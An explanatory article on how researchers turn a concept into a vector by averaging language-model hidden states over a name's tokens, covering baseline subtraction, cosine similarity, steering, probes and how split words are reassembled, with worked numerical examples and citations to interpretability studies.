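# Representing a concept by averaging a language model's hidden states over the tokens that name it

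## What is averaged when a concept is turned into one vector?

A concept vector is a list of numbers that represents a concept, such as "phishing", inside a language model. Researchers compute it from the model's internal states while the model processes text that discusses or names the concept. With one vector per concept, they can measure how close two concepts are, check whether a new text involves a concept, or steer the model's output towards it. The model produces a separate state for each piece of a word (token) at each layer, so researchers have to choose which states to keep and how to combine them. They usually either take a plain average across the tokens or keep only the last token's state.

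### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A fixed procedure called the tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model family has its own tokeniser, so one might keep "phishing" whole while another cuts it into "ph", "ish" and "ing".

The model turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers (also called blocks). A layer does not replace the vector at a position. It computes an update and adds it to what is already there, which is why Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, describes the whole arrangement as a shared channel to which every layer contributes. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one token position after one layer is a hidden state. With l for the layer and t for the token position, the update rule that Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) give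 in *Separating Tongue from Thought* is

h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + f_l( h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, t) )

where f_l is everything layer l computes. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that turns up in many of these studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A three-token name therefore leaves 3 × 32 = 96 hidden states behind, before anyone has averaged anything.

The list inside f_l stops at t because decoder-only models, the type behind most current chatbots, use causal attention, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. In "phishing attack", the state at "attack" can carry information about "phishing", but the state at "phishing" can't carry information about "attack". Of the text around a name, only the part before it can change the name's vector. Older encoder models such as BERT don't have this restriction, and some of the early work on averaging used them.

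### The average over one name

Call the consecutive tokens chosen for reading the span. Mean pooling averages their hidden states at one layer, with equal weight for each:

v = (1/n) Σ h(l, t), summed over the n tokens t of the span

Suppose that "phishing" is split into three tokens and that hidden states have two numbers instead of thousands. At some layer the three states are (7, 2), (2, 6) and (6, 10). Averaging each coordinate gives v = (5, 6), which differs from all three states. Last-token reading would give (6, 10), and max pooling, which takes the largest value in each coordinate, would give (7, 10). *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) lists averaging, last-token reading and max pooling as the common rules.

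In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can tell which of nine sentences an experimenter has tampered with internally. To make the vectors used for the tampering, they ran the prompt "Here is a word: c" for each concept word c, averaged the hidden states over the tokens of c, subtracted the same average taken over 99 baseline words, and scaled the result to length 1. The subtraction removes what all words in that position share. In the toy example, subtracting a baseline average of (2, 2) would leave (3, 4), which has length 5, and scaling would give (0.6, 0.8).

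Two other papers on the same question use different tokens. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) wraps the prompt "Tell me about c" in the model's chat template (the fixed text a chat model expects around a user's message) and takes the hidden state at the last token. That token need not be part of the concept's name. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) averages over every token of the prompt. All three papers present the result as the concept's vector, so if their findings differ, the way they computed the vectors is one possible reason.

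### Three averages with one name

"The mean representation of a concept" can also refer to an average over many texts, or over several names. In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) distinguish two steps. Subword pooling merges the vectors for the pieces of a word within one text, and context combination then merges the resulting vectors for that word from many texts. The steps are independent, so a researcher could keep only the last piece's vector in each text and still average over a thousand texts. Bommasani et al. also tried skipping the second step by feeding the model the word alone, but they considered this input unnatural because the model had probably never seen the word in isolation.

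In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) average over both tokens and contexts in one of their set-ups. For each of 5,000 English nouns, they took 50 sentences from a web corpus, averaged the hidden states of the tokens whose characters overlap the noun in each sentence, and then averaged the 50 results. They compared these vectors with ones from a single fixed prompt asking for the word's meaning, which are averaged over tokens if the noun has several, but not over contexts.

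Averaging over different names for a concept is less common, but Dumas and colleagues did it across languages. They gave Llama 2 7B several prompts that ask for a translation of the same concept, such as BOOK, from different languages, and took the residual stream at the last token of the word to be translated. They averaged these states across the prompts and inserted the average into a new prompt, replacing the states for another word, such as LEMON. When they did this from one of the earlier layers onwards, the model produced the word for "book" in the language the new prompt asked for. The averaged vector improved performance on the translation task, which is evidence against the view that such an average is an incoherent blend of language-specific meanings. The experiment didn't test averaging over the tokens within a name, because it used only the last token of each word.

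Once names differ in length, the order of averaging matters. Suppose a tokeniser keeps "TB" as one token, with hidden state (10, 0), and cuts "tuberculosis" into four tokens whose average is (0, 10). Averaging each mention first and then the two mentions gives (5, 5). Throwing all five tokens into one average gives

[ (10, 0) + 4 × (0, 10) ] / 5 = (2, 8)

The longer name now has four fifths of the weight, only because of how the tokeniser split it. In general, if mention i has n_i tokens and average m_i, averaging over all tokens at once gives Σ n_i m_i / Σ n_i, while averaging each of the k mentions first and then averaging the results gives (1/k) Σ m_i. The two agree when all mentions have the same number of tokens. This is usually the case when a study repeats one word in one form, so the problem can go unnoticed until someone adds synonyms or a second language. Bommasani and colleagues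 and Schiekiera and colleagues both pool each mention first.

### A name or a whole passage

Much of the evidence on pooling concerns whole passages. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compares 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts, mostly with passages of 300 to 500 tokens. Concepts such as academic tone, hedging and narrative usually have no naming tokens to average over, since a writer who hedges does not usually write the word "hedging". Hazenoot and colleagues pool over sentences from company reports and news articles to detect environmental, social or governance content. Henry describes work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers averaged the residual stream over stories about each of 171 emotions and subtracted the average across emotions.

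Averaging over a whole passage uses the same formula but measures something different. A three-token name in a 400-token passage supplies 3 of the 400 states, less than one per cent of the average. Some of the states after the name will carry information about it through attention, along with information about the rest of the passage. *Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over F2* (2026) uses an intermediate case, averaging over a short string that presents the concept. It warns that the method works only while the concept dominates the string, because longer contexts dilute it. Averaging over just the name's tokens largely avoids this dilution, but there are so few states that one unusual token can shift the average a lot. Results from averaging over passages are therefore only weak evidence about averaging over names.

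Differences in length cause the weighting problem here too. Agarwal makes exceptions to her usual passage length, and for deference she allows texts of 8 to 128 tokens. If she had pooled the tokens of all the texts, a 128-token text would have counted sixteen times as much as an 8-token one. She instead reduces each passage to one vector before averaging across passages. *NEAT* (2025), which uses concept vectors to find individual neurons tied to a concept, also works in two steps, averaging over the tokens of each example and then over the examples.

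### What researchers do with the vector

Researchers mostly compare two concept vectors using cosine similarity, which depends on their directions but not their lengths. It is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), that is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the vectors of 500 concepts have an average pairwise similarity of 0.032 after baseline subtraction, but the standard deviation is 0.281, so many pairs are well away from a right angle.

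Difference in means makes a vector by taking the average of examples with a property and subtracting the average of examples without it. If the positive examples are (4, 5) and (6, 7) and the negative ones are (1, 2) and (3, 2), the averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and the difference is (3, 4). Agarwal computes each concept's vector from 700 positive and 700 negative passages. Subtracting a baseline from a named concept's vector has the same form, with that vector in place of the positive average.

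A linear probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states while the model stays fixed. It gives a state h the score w·h + b, where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −5, the state (5, 6) scores 3 + 4.8 − 5 = 2.8 and the state (2, 2) scores −2.2, so the probe classifies the concept as present in the first and absent in the second. Like a concept vector, a probe's weights are a direction, but training picks the direction that best separates the labels, which may not be the direction of the difference between the averages.

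*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "mean pooling" in another sense, for scoring every token with a probe and averaging the scores. If the score is linear, this gives the same result as scoring the average vector v, because the average of w·h + b over the tokens equals w·v + b. The results can differ if a logistic function first maps each token's score to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps one token's extreme score from outweighing the rest.

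AUROC is the probability that such scores rank a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For example, if two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), and the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC is calculated without a cut-off score, so a high value doesn't show which cut-off to use.

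Steering adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs: h becomes h + αv, where α is the strength. With α = 2 and v = (3, 4), the state (1, 1) becomes (7, 9). Strengths can be compared across papers only if the vectors have the same scale. Rubin and colleagues and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* both use a strength of 4. In Rubin and colleagues' work, the added vector is four times as long as a typical hidden state at that layer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* multiplies unscaled concept vectors with an average length of 4,664, so the added vector has an average length of about 18,700. Whether that is large depends on the length of the model's hidden states.

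### What a report has to state

Nobody can recompute a concept vector without knowing the model, the layer, the prompt, the boundaries of the span, the pooling rule and the baseline. Agarwal complains that published steering work typically fixes one pooling rule without testing others, which leaves readers unable to tell whether a gain came from the pooling or from the data, the layer or the way of building the vector. Three of the recipes above look like this side by side:

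| Recipe | Model and layer | Prompt | Span and pooling rule | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3; layer 0 in the main test | "Here is a word: c" | Tokens of c, mean | Mean of 99 words |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B; layer 37 in most tests | "Tell me about c", in the chat template | Last token of the prompt | Mean of 100 common nouns |
| Schiekiera and colleagues, context average | Eight models; every layer after the embeddings | 50 web sentences per noun | Tokens overlapping the noun, mean; then mean over sentences | Mean of all 5,000 nouns |

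Even when a paper states which layer it uses, readers can pick the wrong one because papers number layers differently. Rubin and colleagues use layer 0 for the output of the first layer. Schiekiera and colleagues use it for a token's vector before the first layer, and they leave this vector out because context has not yet affected it. Someone who follows Rubin and colleagues' method with Schiekiera and colleagues' numbering would get a vector that the rest of the prompt has not influenced.

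Span boundaries raise a similar problem. *Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over F2* leaves the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's text, out of the average. But those tokens come earlier in the sequence, so they still affect the hidden states that are averaged. A reader therefore needs the system prompt as well as the span.

Hazenoot and colleagues tested the effect of the prompt by putting seven wordings around the same governance sentences on three models. The accuracy of their concept vectors varied by 7 to 9 percentage points with the wording. They derived those vectors from last-token states with a learning algorithm, so the variation may differ for averages over a name. In the same test, the accuracy of probes on mean-pooled states varied by only 0.6 to 2.4 points.

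## Why average, and why subtract a baseline?

Researchers average partly because names differ in length. Suppose a tokeniser keeps "phishing" whole and cuts "ransomware" into three tokens. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B then holds 4,096 numbers for the first name and 12,288 for the second, but cosine similarity needs two lists of the same length. Averaging gives 4,096 numbers for each name. Using only the last token's hidden state does too, but the argument for averaging is that it uses every token of the name, so variation specific to single tokens, such as the spelling of one piece, can partly cancel.

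### How much the average cancels

A small statistical model gives a rough idea of how much. Take one coordinate of the hidden state and write its value at token t as

h_t = c + e_t

Here c is the part that comes from the concept, which is the same at every token of the name, and e_t is everything else. Suppose that e_t has mean zero and variance σ², and that its values at any two tokens have correlation ρ. Statisticians call e_t noise, which here means variation between tokens that the researcher doesn't care about. The language model computes the same states whenever it reads the same prompt, so this variation isn't random.

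The average over n tokens equals c plus the average of the noise. To find the variance of that second part, add the n variances of σ², add a covariance of ρσ² for each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of different tokens, and divide by n²:

[ nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ² ] / n² = σ² (1 + (n−1)ρ) / n

For a four-token name, the variance of the averaged noise is 0.25σ² if the noise is uncorrelated across tokens (ρ = 0) and 0.625σ² if ρ = 0.5. The standard deviation falls by half in the first case and by only about a fifth in the second.

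The same expression equals ρσ² + (1−ρ)σ²/n, and only the second term shrinks as the name gets longer. With ρ = 0.5, the variance stays above 0.5σ² however many tokens the name has. The correlation is probably well above zero in practice, because the tokens of a name are next to each other in the same prompt and attention carries information from the earlier ones to the later ones.

Averaging over many texts reduces the variance further. If the errors in different texts are independent, averaging a four-token name over 50 texts instead of one lowers the variance from 0.625σ² to 0.0125σ². Real sentences are never fully independent, so the actual gain is smaller, but it can still be far larger than the gain from a few extra tokens.

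### When the tokens do not share the concept

The weakest assumption is that c is the same at every token. If a tokeniser splits "phishing" into "ph", "ish" and "ing", causal attention means that the state at "ph" depends only on that token and the text before it. The word could still be "photo", so that state can't contain much about phishing unless the earlier text makes the word predictable. A phrase such as "red herring" has the same problem even with one token per word, since "red" alone doesn't indicate a misleading clue.

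Suppose that only m of the n tokens carry c, that the others carry none of it, and that the noise is uncorrelated. The average then contains (m/n)c, with noise of standard deviation σ/√n, so its ratio of signal to noise is

(m/√n) × (c/σ)

A single token that carries the concept has a ratio of c/σ, so the average is better only if m is greater than √n. For a four-token name, at least three tokens have to carry the concept. With ρ = 0.5, even three aren't enough, because the average's ratio is then 0.95 times that of the single token, compared with 1.26 times if all four carry the concept. If only the last token carries it, averaging four uncorrelated tokens halves the ratio. Averaging can therefore make a vector noisier or cleaner, and the formula alone can't determine which case applies to a given name.

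### Where one vector per word comes from

The practice of averaging is older than the study of concepts in chatbots. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe gave each word one fixed vector, or static embedding, regardless of the sentence it appeared in. Models such as ELMo and BERT then produced a new vector for each occurrence of a word. These models performed better on most tasks, but researchers' existing interpretability methods were designed for static embeddings and needed one vector per word.

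Bommasani and colleagues reduced a word's hidden states to a single vector using the two steps described earlier (merging the pieces of a word, then merging its occurrences). Across five models and nine sets of trained weights, they found that pooling over many contexts made the vectors significantly better on intrinsic tests, which assess the vectors directly rather than through a larger task. This fits the variance argument, in which extra contexts reduce noise that extra tokens do not.

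They also used the vectors to measure social bias concerning gender, race and religion, but those results were much less clear because different bias measures disagreed dramatically. Having one vector per word evidently didn't settle what that vector implied about the model.

A year earlier, Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, had made static embeddings from ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 by taking the first principal component of a word's vectors from different sentences, rather than their average. This component is the direction that accounts for more of the vectors' variation than any other. The embeddings made from lower layers beat GloVe and a similar method, FastText, on many benchmarks. But on average, a static embedding explained no more than 5 per cent of the variance in a word's contextual vectors in any layer of the three models. A vector can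 do well on a benchmark that tests whether "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "car" and still leave out nearly all the effect of context, including which sense of the word is meant, because the comparison doesn't depend on most of what a sentence adds to the word.

*One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) points out that averaging over contexts also requires a large corpus and many runs of the model for each word. The introspection studies discussed earlier instead use one short prompt per word. This takes much less computation, but the effects of different contexts no longer cancel out, so whatever the prompt contributes goes into every vector.

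### What all words share

Averaging reduces noise only if the noise is zero on average. If every hidden state contains the same large offset, the average contains it too. Hidden states in language models do have such an offset. Ethayarajh found that the vectors of all words are anisotropic in every layer of the models he studied, meaning that they tend to point in a similar direction instead of spreading evenly around zero.

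An offset shared by every hidden state can make opposite concepts look similar. Suppose the concept parts of two words are (0, 7) and (0, −7), and every state also contains an offset of (24, 0). The raw averages are then (24, 7) and (24, −7). Both have length 25, so their cosine similarity is (576 − 49) / 625 ≈ 0.84, which is high because most of each vector is the offset. Subtracting the offset from both averages brings the similarity back to −1.

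Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, turned this into a method for language models, following earlier work that had subtracted the mean from static embeddings. They write each state from a set of example texts as

x_i = α_i f + b + v_i

where f is the vector for what the examples have in common (a genre, for instance), α_i is how strongly it appears at token i, b is the offset shared by all states, and v_i is noise. If the noise is independent and zero on average, then the average over many tokens approaches αf + b, where α is the mean of the α_i. The average over a sample of ordinary training text is roughly b. Subtracting the second from the first leaves αf, which has the direction they want.

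One experiment tested centring on 200 fantasy, 200 science fiction and 200 sports stories written by GPT-3.5. It averaged GPT-2 XL's hidden states over each set and checked which output words each average favoured. Without centring, the top five words at layer 29 were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy vector favoured "enchanted" and "mystical", the science fiction vector "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sports vector "victorious" and "cheering". The raw averages presumably contained information about genre too, but the offset obscured it.

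Centring also improved results on a quantitative test. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the states of GPT-J-6B over examples of a task, such as giving the capital of a country, and added the resulting vector to the model's states while it attempted the task without examples. At layer 15, accuracy across six tasks was 45.7 per cent with centring and 29.2 per cent without. Most of that gain came from two tasks, country capitals and English-to-French translation, and centring didn't help at every layer.

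It's not clear when centring will help most. Changes in the offset between layers didn't predict the benefit, though one would expect centring to help most in the models and layers with the largest offset. The offset was much smaller in the two Llama 2 models than in GPT-J-6B or GPT-NeoX-20B. Researchers working on a new model should therefore measure the offset before assuming that raw averages are useless or that subtraction has fixed them.

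### The baseline is part of the definition

Subtraction removes whatever the concept's texts share with the baseline but leaves every difference between them, including some that may have nothing to do with the concept. The genre vectors, for example, came from short stories written by GPT-3.5, while the baseline was web text of the kind used to train GPT-2. At layer 1, the words that the centred fantasy vector disfavoured most included "Reply", "Advertisement" and "News", and for science fiction they included "Opinion" and "Reuters". These look like web vocabulary rather than opposites of either genre, which suggests that each vector partly represents the difference between stories and web pages.

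The objection applies to single words as well. The concept vector is m − b, where m is the average for the concept and b is the average for the baseline, so changing b changes the vector. In the toy example from the previous section, the average for "phishing" was (5, 6), and subtracting a baseline of (2, 2) gave (3, 4). A baseline of (1, 9) would give (4, −3), which is at a right angle to (3, 4). The two vectors therefore have a cosine similarity of 0, even though the model and the prompt for "phishing" are the same.

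The choice of baseline affects what the vector means. If the baseline words are everyday objects such as desks and glaciers, the vector for "phishing" will include whatever separates online crime from household goods and scenery, such as computing, deception, harm, and perhaps the "-ing" ending. If the baseline is "fishing", "gardening" and "cooking", the ending should largely drop out. If it is "ransomware", "spyware" and "password theft", much of the crime and computing should drop out too, leaving what distinguishes phishing from other attacks. All three vectors could be called "phishing". A researcher who finds that the first one is close to the vector for "malware" may have found only that both words are about computer crime.

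*Detecting the Disturbance* uses a much narrower contrast than a list of nouns for some of its concept vectors. For each of five abstract concepts, it compares 20 sentences that express the concept with 20 that express something else. For betrayal, a friend reveals a secret in one set and keeps it safe in the other, so the vector might equally be called "disloyalty as opposed to loyalty". For appreciation, it compares "I think you're wonderful" with "I think you're okay", which contrasts enthusiasm with indifference rather than with criticism. For shutdown, some of the contrasting sentences deny that a shutdown is coming, so the vector may also contain the difference between affirmative and negative sentences.

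One advantage of a broad baseline is that it doesn't tie the vector to a particular opposite. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, makes the related point that reversing a vector that compares one word with the mean of many gives something with no obvious meaning, whereas reversing "love minus hate" gives "hate minus love". A broad baseline also performed well when Jorgensen and colleagues tried to make GPT-2 Small's continuations of toxic comments less toxic. They found that an average over loving texts, minus the average over ordinary text, did at least as well as the difference between "Love" and "Hate".

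A broad baseline is also fairly stable. If the vectors of individual words have variance τ² and a researcher draws B words at random, the baseline average has variance τ²/B. With 100 words, its standard deviation is a tenth of τ, so replacing a few words barely changes the average. But adding words reduces only random variation. If all 100 words are everyday nouns, adding another 100 everyday nouns won't remove the difference between everyday nouns and "phishing".

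Some comparisons don't depend on the baseline. If two concepts have averages m₁ and m₂, then (m₁ − b) − (m₂ − b) = m₁ − m₂ for any baseline b, so the distance between their vectors and the direction from one to the other stay the same. Their cosine similarity, which most studies report, does depend on the baseline. A researcher who worries about the choice of baseline can report distances before scaling the vectors to length 1, or repeat the cosine comparison with a second baseline.

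The objection is harder to answer for properties that differ from word to word, because subtracting the same vector from every word can't remove them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examines 500 concept vectors, all made with the same baseline. The main axis along which they vary accounts for 18.4 per cent of their variance after scaling. It nearly coincides with a direction that favours "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other, which the paper tentatively interprets as something like confidence. Another direction in the paper separates casual from formal language. Two words can therefore have similar vectors because the model treats both as matters of fact, even if they have little else in common. Some of this might still count as meaning, since "granite" is arguably a more factual topic than "betrayal".

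### The introspection recipes step by step

The introspection studies all use a vector that represents a word, but they differ in where they read it. Lindsey puts the word, in lower case, into the user message "Tell me about {word}." and records the residual stream at the colon after the label that introduces the assistant's reply. He does the same for 100 baseline words, averages their states, and subtracts that average from the word's state. He does not average over the word's tokens, because he reads a single state after the model has processed all of them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* follows the same procedure on open models.

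Rubin and colleagues take hidden states from the tokens of the concept's name, using the prompt, averaging and scaling described earlier. They list their 19 concepts, which include origami, pancakes and lighthouses, but they don't list their 99 baseline words. These may be the same as Lindsey's 100 words, of which only 99 are different because "Butterflies" appears twice.

*Detecting the Disturbance* takes its nouns and baseline words from Lindsey but averages over every token of the prompt. It gives the number of baseline words as 50 in the main text and 100 in the appendix, so anyone repeating the work would have to check the code. The last column of this table is mostly inferred from how each recipe works, since none of the papers measures it directly.

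| Recipe | States read | Baseline | What may remain besides the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey; *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Last token of the prompt, after the name | Same state for 100 words | How the model is about to answer a request about this word |
| Rubin and colleagues | Tokens of the name | Same average for 99 words | Spelling, grammatical form and number of tokens |
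| *Detecting the Disturbance*, nouns | Every token of the prompt | Same average for the baseline words | A trace of the prompt's wording that depends on the name's length |
| *Detecting the Disturbance*, abstract concepts | Every token of 20 sentences | Same average for 20 contrasting sentences | Anything else that separates the two sets, such as negation |

Lindsey takes the hidden state at the colon, where the model prepares the first word of its reply. Much of that preparation is the same for every "Tell me about" request, and subtracting the baseline removes it. But some of it depends on the word. The model might be preparing to define "granite" but to ask what the user means by "contraptions". The axis from "facts" to "confused" in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. For a word like "phishing", the model could also be preparing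 to warn the user or refuse. To isolate the concept, a researcher would have to separate it from the model's reaction to the request.

The model is not yet about to reply when it processes the name's tokens, so Rubin and colleagues' vector should contain less information about the reply and probably more about the form of the word. Their main test uses vectors from the output of the first layer, where the model has had only one layer to combine the pieces of a name or relate them to the prompt. These vectors may therefore depend more on the particular tokens than on their meaning. Scaling to length 1 can also amplify noise. If a word's vector is close to the baseline average, subtraction leaves a short vector, and if that vector is mostly noise, scaling makes it as long as the vector for a clearly distinct concept.

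When the average covers the whole prompt, subtracting a baseline doesn't fully cancel the fixed wording if the concept's name and the baseline words differ in number of tokens. Because of causal attention, the tokens before the name have the same states whichever word follows, but their weight in the average depends on the name's length. Suppose seven tokens come before the name and none after it. The fixed tokens make up 7/8 (0.875) of the average for a one-token name and 7/10 (0.7) for a three-token name. If all the baseline words have one token, subtraction leaves the three-token name with −0.175 times the average state of the fixed tokens. Every three-token name gets the same leftover, which makes such names look more alike than they are. Averaging over the name alone avoids this, and so does choosing baseline words with the same number of tokens as the concept's name.

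How much these leftovers matter depends on what the vector is used for. Rubin and colleagues mostly test whether a model can identify which sentence had a vector added to it, and the vector hardly needs to mean anything for that. When they added vectors at layer 6 of the released 32B model, it picked the right sentence in 42.8 per cent of trials with concept vectors and 32.6 per cent with random directions. Guessing would give 11.1 per cent.

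Lindsey's main test is more demanding, because the model has to name the concept as well as detect the disturbance. Claude Opus 4.1 managed this in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey reversed the concept vectors, the model detected them about as often at a suitable strength, but the words it named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no pattern. The correct answers in the main test are good evidence that the vectors contain the intended concepts, but they don't rule out that the vectors contain something else as well. Lindsey lists this as a limitation and suggests more varied experiments with vectors obtained in different ways.

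## What happens when the concept's name is split into several tokens?

If a tokeniser cuts "phishing" into "ph", "ish" and "ing", none of the three tokens means phishing. The model can still answer questions about phishing, so it must combine the pieces somewhere. This process, called detokenisation, happens mostly at the last piece, the only one whose state can draw on the whole name. Averaging over the name therefore mixes one state for the complete word with others computed from only part of it.

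### How the pieces become a word

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) then transforms the state at each position separately. For "phishing", attention brings information about "ph" and "ish" to the position of "ing". The feed-forward network then combines it with the information about "ing" and adds the result to the residual stream. Over several layers, the state at "ing" comes to represent the whole word.

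Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found evidence for this sequence in Llama 2 7B. They took 10,000 English words that the tokeniser splits into two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They classified each test item as a word or a nonword using the four labelled examples with the most similar hidden states. Accuracy with the last token's hidden state was near chance in the first layers and peaked at 89 per cent at layer 13. Accuracy with the penultimate token's state reached only 61 per cent. This gap suggests that the classifier was not merely detecting familiar token sequences, because the first tokens of a real word also often occur together and it should then have worked at the penultimate token too.

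Kaplan and colleagues tested which word the hidden state at the last token represents. They split words that have their own token into two to five pieces and compared the last piece's state with the model's table of token vectors. At the best layer, the closest entry was the original word in more than 80 per cent of cases. Words without their own token have no entry in the table, so for these they inserted the last piece's state into a prompt to repeat a word and checked whether the model wrote the right one. It did so for 64 per cent of the words with states from layers 5 to 7, but for 22.6 per cent it never did with a state from any layer. The model may have no representation of those words as wholes, or the test may fail to extract it.

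They also split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the feed-forward updates at "ing" that matched the full word. These updates occurred in about 5 per cent of layers. Deleting them reduced the share of words they could identify from 85 to 18 per cent, while deleting the same number of random updates had little effect. This is stronger evidence than the classifier's accuracy because it shows that forming the word depends on those updates.

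The whole word emerges at the last piece, where information about the individual pieces becomes harder to find. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to identify the current token or a nearby one from a hidden state. At the last token of multi-token words and of names such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. It didn't drop this way at earlier tokens of a name, such as "Star". The last token's hidden state may still contain the information in a form that linear probes miss, but averaging over all the pieces would bring some of it back into the vector.

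### Two splits of the same word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, examined which components do this. They took words that have their own token and made the model process them in pieces, so that they could use the state for the intact word as a reference. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the state at the last piece and the state for the intact word, near the end of the model (layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2 7B). This similarity predicts the model's behaviour fairly well. Among the fifth of splits with the highest similarity, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent in the lowest fifth.

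Where a word is split can greatly change what the model predicts next. After "ad" + "vanced", the model predicted almost the same continuations as after the intact word "advanced", including "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word ("draft" or "diet"). Similarly, "sh" + "own" worked, but after "show" + "n" the top prediction was "ights", as in "nights". Busigin and Pinter picked "shown" and four other examples from the words with the largest gap between their best and worst splits, so these cases don't show how often such failures occur.

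The main experiment used pairs of split words that share either their last piece or their first, with more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. "Poor" and "error" can both be split to end in "or", but "po" + "or" reached a similarity of 0.91 with its intact word and "err" + "or" only 0.48. Since the last piece is the same, the difference must come from what attention brings from the first piece. When the first piece is shared, as in "fo" + "lder" (0.94) and "fo" + "od" (0.51), attention brings almost the same information to the last position, so the difference has to come mainly from how the model processes the last piece itself.

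Using activation patching, they copied the output of one component from the successful run in each pair into the failed one, let the model finish, and measured how far the final state moved towards the successful word, where 0 per cent means no effect and 100 per cent means a match with the successful run. In pairs with the same last piece, copying the attention output of the model's second layer moved the state 53 per cent of the way. In pairs with the same first piece, it moved the state only 1 per cent, but copying the feed-forward output of that layer moved it 53 per cent. Attention therefore supplies the information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network uses it to build the word.

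Attention in early layers also moves information between ordinary words, so Busigin and Pinter used pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat" to test whether the effect was specific to split words. On a measure that works for both, the same attention patch closed 50.8 per cent of the gap for split words and 6.2 per cent for these pairs.

Three attention heads (parallel units within the attention part of a layer) account for most of the effect, but the vectors they write barely resemble the vector for the intact word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. In longer words, the middle pieces also pass on information about the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the states at the middle pieces with those from a failed run, similarity at the last piece fell by up to 9 per cent in three-token words and 21 per cent in five-token words. The states at the middle pieces contain information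 the model needs to form the word, but they don't yet represent the word.

Both steps appeared in all twelve models tested, from eight families, but the number of layers varied. The main factor seems to be how a model encodes token positions. Six of the models use rotary position embedding, which gives the attention mechanism the distance between two tokens. Five use learned absolute positions, which give each place in the text its own vector. The table shows the first layer, counting from zero, at which copying the last piece's state closed at least 80 per cent of the gap.

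| Position encoding | Two-token words | Four-token words |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary (six models, including Llama 2 7B) | Layers 1 to 3 | Layers 5 to 6 |
| Learned absolute (five models, including GPT-2 XL) | Layers 5 to 10 | Layers 11 to 17 |

The twelfth model, BLOOM-7B1, uses a third scheme and needed 5 layers for two tokens and 17 for four. A researcher who reads every name at the same early layer may therefore be comparing short words whose tokens have already been combined with long words whose tokens have not. In their main test, Rubin and colleagues read names right after the first layer. In Llama 2 7B, patching at that layer had no effect because the second token had not yet received information from the first. If OLMo 3 works the same way, Rubin and colleagues' vectors for names with several tokens were averages of nearly separate token representations.

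Busigin and Pinter could only test words that have their own token, because other words have no single-token version to compare with. This is their main limitation, since researchers average over pieces when a name has no token of its own. Kaplan and colleagues did study such words, though with a less controlled test, so it seems likely that the same process applies to them.

### What this means for the average

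By the earlier formula, averaging a four-token name is better than using a single informative token only if at least three of the four tokens carry the concept. The evidence on detokenisation suggests that the number is often close to one when the name is a single word split into fragments. Averaging is better suited to phrases such as "network security", where the state at "network" already represents a complete and relevant word.

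Averaging can also make names look related because they are spelled alike. With causal attention, two names that begin with the same token have identical states at that token in every layer if the text before them is the same. Suppose a tokeniser cuts "phishing" and "pharming" into two tokens each, both starting with "ph". Call the shared state a and the two final states b and c, and assume all three are orthogonal and have length 1. The averages are (a + b)/2 and (a + c)/2. Their dot product is 1/4 and each has squared length 1/2, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, whereas the last tokens alone would give 0. Subtracting a general baseline wouldn't help much, since few baseline words start with "ph".

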